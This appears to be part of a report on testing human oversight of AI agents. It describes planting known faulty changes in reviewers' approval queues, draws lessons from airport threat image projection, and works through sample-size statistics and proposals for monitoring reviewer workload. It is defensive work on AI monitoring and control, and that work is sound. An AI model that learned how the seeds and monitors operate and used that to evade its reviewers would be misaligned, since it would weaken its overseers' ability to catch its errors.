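1. **Choose realistic faults.** Good candidates are mistakes the agent has made before, such as "may" in place of "shall" or a price of 41.00 instead of 4.10. Some seeds should be omissions. A second expert confirms that each one is wrong and that a reviewer could discover the fault from the material on the screen.
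2. **Insert them at about the natural rate, in varied positions.** If roughly 2% of the agent's changes are bad, one seed for every 50 changes is reasonable. Software picks the place at random, both within the session and within a long change, since reviewers may catch fewer faults in the last file. A seed needs the same format, labels and timing as the agent's other changes.
3. **Block them from taking effect.** The system keeps a hidden list of seeds and refuses to apply anything on it, whichever button the reviewer presses. If a seed temporarily replaced a real change, that change goes back into the queue for its own decision.
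4. **Record the hits.** A rejection counts only if the reviewer identifies the planted fault. Someone who rejects the price change because of a misplaced comma has not caught the wrong price.
5. **Tell the reviewer afterwards.** The screen shows the fault and where the evidence for it was, so that each miss teaches the reviewer something.

Planting known errors in the queue measures only how many of them reviewers catch. To estimate false alarms as well, the organisation can add old changes that proved harmless, or have a second person examine the real changes that reviewers stopped.

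Where the seeds enter the process also matters. Suppose a company runs 100 seeds through its risk score, which sends 80 to reviewers, who stop 56. The reviewers caught 70% of the seeds they saw, but the whole process caught only 56%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies report this end-to-end figure for agent activity, so that it reflects what automatic monitoring misses as well as what people miss. It also notes that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has tested Anthropic's auto mode and a similar OpenAI tool by planting failures in records of agents' work.

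### Fake threats in airport X-rays

Airports have the longest experience with seeds in daily work. In *threat image projection*, an X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. The idea of using seeds is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it in *One year later* to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

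In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied four years of data from a European airport, covering nearly 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners. The machines added a threat image to 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspected something pressed a button and learned at once whether the threat was a projection. If it was, the screener had to check the same bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspected the bag further.

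The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who caught more projected threats also did better in these tests. When a screener's projection score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of finding a real item were nearly 50% higher, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Scores on seeded threats can therefore give some indication of how well screeners detect real ones.

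Projection scores also overstated how well screeners detected real threats. Screeners found 79% of the real items in covert tests, a lower share than they found of projected items. Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that someone with a projection score of 90% would catch 90% of real threats.

It is less clear whether projected threats make screeners better at finding real ones. In theory they should, because they make threats less rare and give screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. The average score rose over the four years, but screeners may have been learning to recognise the stored images, and the study had no comparison group that worked without projections. The best evidence of a benefit comes from the laboratory search experiments by Becker and colleagues, in which added targets helped people mainly with real targets that looked similar to the added ones.

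### How many seeds a test needs

Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 20 seeds. Their hit rate in the test is 70%, but luck has a large effect on such a small sample. A common way to express this is the 95% *Wilson interval*, a range calculated so that it should contain the true rate in about 95% of such tests:

[*p* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²)] / (1 + 3.84/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed hit rate and *n* is the number of seeds. With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 20, this gives 0.668 ± 0.187, or roughly 48% to 85%. The reviewers might be missing anywhere from one in seven to half of the bad changes.

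| Seeds caught | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 280 of 400 | 70% | 65% to 74% |

Detecting an improvement takes more seeds still, because both the old rate and the new one are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of seeds needed in each period is about:

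*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% takes 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290 seeds before the change and 290 after it. A team of four that reviews 100 changes a day, with one seed in every 50, gets two seeds a day, so it would need 145 working days for each period, or more than a year in all. Detecting a rise from 70% to 90% would take only about 59 seeds per period, but that is still three months of testing.

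Individual scores take longer to become useful. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. They needed about 100 projected threats per screener to reach 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication. To reach 0.9, a better basis for decisions about someone's job, they needed between 357 and 728. Each member of the four-person team sees one seed every two days, so reaching 100 would take about ten months.

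Pooling results helps if several teams do similar work. Ten such teams would together see 290 seeds in 15 working days. But the average could hide one team that reads almost nothing. The analysis also has to account for repeated answers from the same person or to the same seed, because they provide less information than independent ones.

Replaying past incidents is faster. An organisation can collect bad changes that once got through, mix them with ordinary ones and have reviewers judge them in a separate session. If 20 people each judge 15 past incidents mixed with 135 harmless changes, that yields 300 judgements of bad changes in a few days. For cases whose right answer is uncertain, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends having people work out the answer with enough time and resources. The organisation then compares that answer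 with reviewers' judgements under a normal workload.

A replay session will probably overstate the everyday hit rate, because errors are common in it and reviewers know they are being tested. The radiologists who read the same mammograms in the laboratory and the clinic missed far fewer cancers in the laboratory. Replays are therefore better for comparing two designs than for estimating how many errors get through in everyday work.

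### Objections to hidden tests

Reviewers may learn to recognise the seeds, as airport screeners say they sometimes do. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected threats, and 34% of the images looked wrong in some way. For example, a bomb might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie where no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those in bags.

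Such flaws seem to have inflated scores only slightly. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, a follow-up with 83 screeners, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that threats at an odd angle to the other items were easier to catch. They estimated that without this flaw the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. This estimate doesn't cover people who remember a seed from last month, so a review team also needs to retire old seeds. Buser and colleagues suggest replacing the easiest threats once the average score approaches 90%, which also makes it easier to tell good screeners from very good ones.

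More seriously, seeds may differ from the agent's real mistakes. Copying past mistakes reduces the difference but doesn't remove it, because it includes only mistakes that somebody noticed, and a new model may make different ones. The best remedy is the equivalent of a covert test, in which a second expert carefully rechecks a random sample of approved changes. Yu and colleagues also suggest a second inspection when one reviewer approves a long run of changes. Rechecking can't replace seeds, because real misses are rare. If six of 970 approved changes are bad, an expert who rechecks 200 of them will find only about one.

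Seeds also make errors look more common than they are. If 1% of real changes are bad, adding one seed per 100 changes nearly doubles the share of bad items in the queue, which should make reviewers more suspicious. Airports want this effect, and the measured hit rate is misleading only if an organisation later removes the seeds, since reviewers may then become less careful again. Keeping a low, steady rate of seeds avoids this problem. It is also important to track false alarms, because more suspicious reviewers will stop more good changes.

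Feedback can also cause mistakes. A screener who hears that no projected threat is present may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. In an approval queue, a reviewer who learns that a change wasn't a test might withdraw a correct rejection. Revealing the seeds at the end of a session avoids this but delays feedback.

Finally, staff may resent being tested in secret. Only the individual tests have to be hidden, and the screeners in the airport study knew that the programme was monitoring them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* calls for labour protections and safeguards against using such tests to punish people. One reason for these safeguards is that a low score can be bad luck. If ten reviewers all have a true hit rate of 70% and each sees 20 seeds, there is a 39% chance that at least one will catch half or fewer. Reporting results by team, and giving individual results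 only to the person concerned, keeps most of the benefit of testing.

### Comparing two displays fairly

Seeds can also show which of two approval screens works better, provided reviewers are assigned to the screens at random. If reviewers chose for themselves, careful people might prefer the more detailed screen and make it look better than it is. Meta's trials of AI patches used random assignment but did not count the errors caught, which a comparison of approval screens should also do.

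The follow-up study of X-ray images is a good model for testing a review queue. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to one of four sets of images and varied the order of the parts within each set. Every bag appeared with the threat for some screeners and without it for others, so an unusually confusing bag could not distort the comparison.

For an approval queue, the designer could prepare two sets of changes of similar difficulty. Each reviewer judges one set on each screen, with the order of the screens and the set shown on each chosen at random. Reviewers may carry habits from the first screen to the second, so the designer should check whether the results from the first half alone lead to the same conclusion. The designer should also fix the number of seeded errors and the main measure in advance, to avoid stopping the test when the results happen to look good.

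If one screen has risk marks, the results need to be split by whether the detector marks the error. For the plain screen, this means counting separately the errors that the detector would have marked. Here are invented results for 2,000 decisions on each screen:

| | Plain diff | Diff with risk marks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the detector marks (150) | 105 caught (70%) | 132 caught (88%) |
| Errors the detector misses (50) | 35 caught (70%) | 15 caught (30%) |
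| All errors (200) | 140 caught (70%) | 147 caught (73.5%) |
| Good changes stopped (of 1,800) | 54 | 54 |
| Average time per change | 10 minutes | 8 minutes |

Reviewers using the marked screen work faster and catch more errors in total, but they catch less than half as many of the unmarked errors as reviewers using the plain screen. This difference isn't visible in the total alone, but it would matter if a new version of the agent made mistakes that the detector found only half the time. Reviewers would then catch 59% of errors overall on the marked screen, compared with 70% on the plain screen.

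### What to record and when to slow the agents down

Two proposals from 2026 would make such measurements routine. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes that banks prove human approval is real before they describe an agent as supervised. The evidence would include how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, whether the screen names the affected resource and the consequences, and the quality of a sample of reviews. It would also include tests with harmless but wrong proposals that the system intercepts. If the logs show people approving by reflex, the bank would have to classify the agent as one that completes whole tasks by itself and asks for help only when needed, regardless of its settings.

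This is a sensible rule, but nobody has yet established which log patterns distinguish careful approval from reflexive approval. The paper lists this as an open question, along with whether complacency tests predict how people will respond to unusual cases in real operations.

Reid and colleagues, who wrote their report for the Australian government, focus on workload. They recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, at each level of risk and over a fixed period, and tracking six figures:

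- the age of the requests in the queue
- approvals per hour
- the time a reviewer spends on each request
- how often reviewers pass a request to someone else
- how often they overrule the agent
- the share of seeded errors they catch

When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers.

The report doesn't give a number for the limit, and the right one surely varies with the work. A team can use seeds to find its own. If it catches 72% of them at four changes an hour and 51% at six, the limit should be nearer four, even if reviewers can keep up with six. Airport data can also help a team decide how long a session should last. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which the hit rate for projected threats dropped by 2% after ten minutes under a high workload,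 then declined faster as the shift went on.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, will require developers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices.
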